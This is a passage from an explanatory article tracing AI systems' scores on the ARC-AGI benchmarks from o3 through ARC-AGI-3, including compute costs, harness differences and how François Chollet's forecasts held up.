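| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's software | June 2024 | about 50% (public puzzles) | Thousands of Python programs |
| o1-preview and o1 | late 2024 | up to 32% | Written-out reasoning |
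| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Jeremy Berman's software | 2024 | 53% | Programs improved by a genetic algorithm |
| o3 | December 2024 | 75.7% and 87.5% | Written-out reasoning at two compute settings |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about 10% | Direct answer |

Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives the scores for o1 and Berman, and The Decoder gives the one for GPT-4.5. The systems did not all face the same set of puzzles, so small differences between their scores mean little. Cole's model had extra training on each test puzzle, and without it that kind of model scored only 1 or 2 per cent. Chollet took this as evidence that a model has to learn during the test, which language models normally cannot do.

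### What o3 did, and at what cost

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published o3's results on 100 puzzles it had kept off the public internet. OpenAI had asked for tests at two levels of compute.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
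| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens, or some 45,000 words, for a puzzle that most people solve in under a minute. Using 172 times the compute solved about 12 more puzzles, at a cost of roughly $38,000 each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the token counts, because ARC Prize later recalculated them using the prices of other OpenAI models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded $6,677 for 400 public puzzles at the smaller setting, but ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772 for the same run.

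o3 passed the contest's 85 per cent target but could not win its $500,000 grand prize. Entries had to run offline on a separate set of 100 private puzzles, and winners had to publish their code, according to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*. Knoop had said in June that he expected ARC to take years to solve. Six months later o3 had beaten the target outside the rules, and a combination of low-compute contest entries could score 81 per cent on the private puzzles.

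OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. Chollet had told Patel that training on millions of generated puzzles would defeat the purpose of the test, but that a model could fairly learn core knowledge from ARC-like examples. Training on a few hundred puzzles would be fair by that standard. However, OpenAI gave no details of the training, and ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without that training. According to *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called the result a very impressive leap but cautioned that outsiders knew too little about how o1 and o3 worked.

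### Whether o3 is a language model

Chollet accepted at once that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen, but not that this proved him wrong about language models. In his view, older models fetched a stored procedure, while o3 put together a new one in words and then followed it. He thought o3 probably searched through many possible chains of reasoning while another model judged them, though he called this speculation. He wrote that the result "proves that architecture is everything", because no amount of compute would have given GPT-4 the same score.

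Critics answer that o3 is a language model with further training. It still writes one token at a time, and reinforcement learning has changed which tokens it tends to write. OpenAI has not published o3's design, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released a month later, supports the critics. It reasoned at length without a separate program to guide its search while answering. Chollet had also criticized o3 for relying on reasoning written and labelled by human experts. R1-Zero was trained without such examples, so the method does not require them, though OpenAI may have used them for o3.

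The model had been trained differently and had far more room to write before answering, so "architecture" was probably the wrong word for these changes. But GPT-4.5 scored low despite its size, which supports Chollet's point about scaling alone.

On ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, "language model" describes how a system answers rather than what kind of network it is. The leaderboard separates "Base LLMs", which answer in one pass, from "Reasoning Systems", and gives Claude 3.7 as an example of a base model. Users could also switch on extended reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would move the same parameters into the other category.

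Chollet's position in June 2024 is clearer than usual in such disputes because Patel described something close to o3 to him in advance. Patel said his friends in the field expected to add reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning that led to correct answers, and thought this would be fairly straightforward. Chollet said that was an empirical question, but his intuition was that building this kind of reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part", whereas enlarging the memory was easy.

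Both men were thus treating reinforcement learning as something added to a language model. If "language model" excludes that addition, o3 is not the kind of system Chollet had dismissed, and his claim about plain language models still stands. But he was wrong about how hard the addition would be, since OpenAI introduced o1 three months after the interview. The word "off-ramp" encouraged people to take "language model" to mean any system built around next-token prediction, and anyone who did can reasonably count o3 as a refutation. Chollet himself described the base language model as the part that guides o3's search, so it is hard to see that model as a wrong turn.

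### ARC-AGI-2 and practice in advance

Chollet estimated that o3 might score below 30 per cent on the next version of the test, even with high compute, while a smart person would score over 95. ARC Prize released that version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but its rules combine several steps, and people take about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 on the original. In May 2025 the mark for AI systems was 3.0 per cent, far below the 30 per cent in Chollet's estimate.

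The best systems' scores had risen to between 40 and 50 per cent by December 2025, Knoop told Fast Company in an article excerpted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. By July 2026 the top score was 92.5 per cent, the same figure OpenAI gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra reached 95.0 per cent in September.

Chollet told Fast Company that the companies' approach amounted to "preemptive brute forcing", or trying to guess every possible task in advance. He had warned Patel in 2024 that a developer could always cheat with enough generated puzzles. Companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from this approach.

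Cognizant's experiment gives a rough idea of how far practice alone can go. Its researchers trained a model with only 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. Training and testing took about four hours on one chip. With two guesses per puzzle, the model solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, roughly o3's score at the smaller setting, though on different puzzles. A system trained only on ARC can therefore do well on the original test, which weakens the case for treating a high score there as a sign of general intelligence. The same model scored only about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Practice on puzzles probably helped the leading models with ARC-AGI-2, but this result suggests they needed something more. A much larger model with far more practice might close some of the gap.

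### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, drops the example pairs. The system enters a simple turn-based game with no instructions and has to learn by acting what its moves do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game. The best model at launch scored 0.5 per cent, and later models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Replays showed models dropping correct ideas and keeping wrong ones. They often identified what one action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

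The scores rose within months. OpenAI's comparison table lists 17.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September 2026 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

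| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves and needed fewer calls to the model. At the end of October, the news site EconoTimes was still reporting the September scores.

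OpenAI had pressed for the change of harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and condensing long conversations had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because it treats every model the same. The Provider Adapter result is more relevant to Chollet's question of whether such a system can learn an unfamiliar game. A person would not have to forget most of her reasoning between moves, and OpenAI says the settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Astra's parameters stay fixed, so whatever it learns about a game is in the text it keeps, and losing part of that text lowered its score by 37 points.

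ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It also found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. This approach resembles the mixture of pattern recognition and symbolic programs that Chollet recommended in 2024, except that the model produced the symbols itself.

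Astra's score still does not settle the matter under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which takes into account how much experience a system brings to a task. Astra learned each game in few moves, but only after pretraining on more text than any person could read and perhaps after practising on similar games. People bring experience too, as Patel argued, noting that some ARC puzzles resemble arcade games. There is no agreed way to count either kind of experience, and ARC Prize's efficiency measure counts only moves.

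### Chollet's revised estimates

In response to the o3 result, Chollet wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI capabilities needed updating. He later cut his estimate of the time to AGI from ten years to five, according to the newsletter AI Fire. He did so because models had begun to show fluid intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and not because they had become larger.

Chollet continued to point out gaps. In December 2024 he noted that o3 still failed some puzzles that people find very easy, and that its plans were in words, so it could not run them like code to check whether they worked. Astra's near-perfect score makes the complaint about easy puzzles harder to sustain, at least for the kinds of puzzle ARC Prize has made so far. In Fast Company he said he expected companies to beat ARC-AGI-3 the same way they beat its predecessor, but with more difficulty and at greater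 expense.

Chollet's criterion for AGI is that people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A commenter on the forum thread predicted that models would soon do well on ARC-AGI-3, that Chollet would accuse companies of gaming it, and that he would then release a fourth version. The prediction about scores came true. Saying that new versions move the goalposts is a little unfair, since Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that the benchmark was imperfect and that he planned to replace it. But under his criterion, one more puzzle that AI fails could always postpone the conclusion that AGI has arrived.

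### How his forecasts fared

Chollet told Patel he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80 per cent on ARC within a year. He was right about models that answer directly, which stayed at about 10 per cent. But o3 scored 87.5 per cent within six months, so the forecast was wrong if "language model" includes systems like o3. He was also wrong to expect that reasoning would be very hard to add to a language model.

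The claim that scaling alone will not produce AGI is undecided, and it is becoming less important in practice because no leading company now relies on scaling alone. Chollet's description of language models as an "off-ramp" is too vague to grade, although the systems with the best scores on all three versions of his test have a language model at their core.

When Patel asked him to imagine that AI had automated remote jobs such as programming within five years, Chollet answered that there would be more software engineers by then. Anyone will be able to check that forecast in June 2029.
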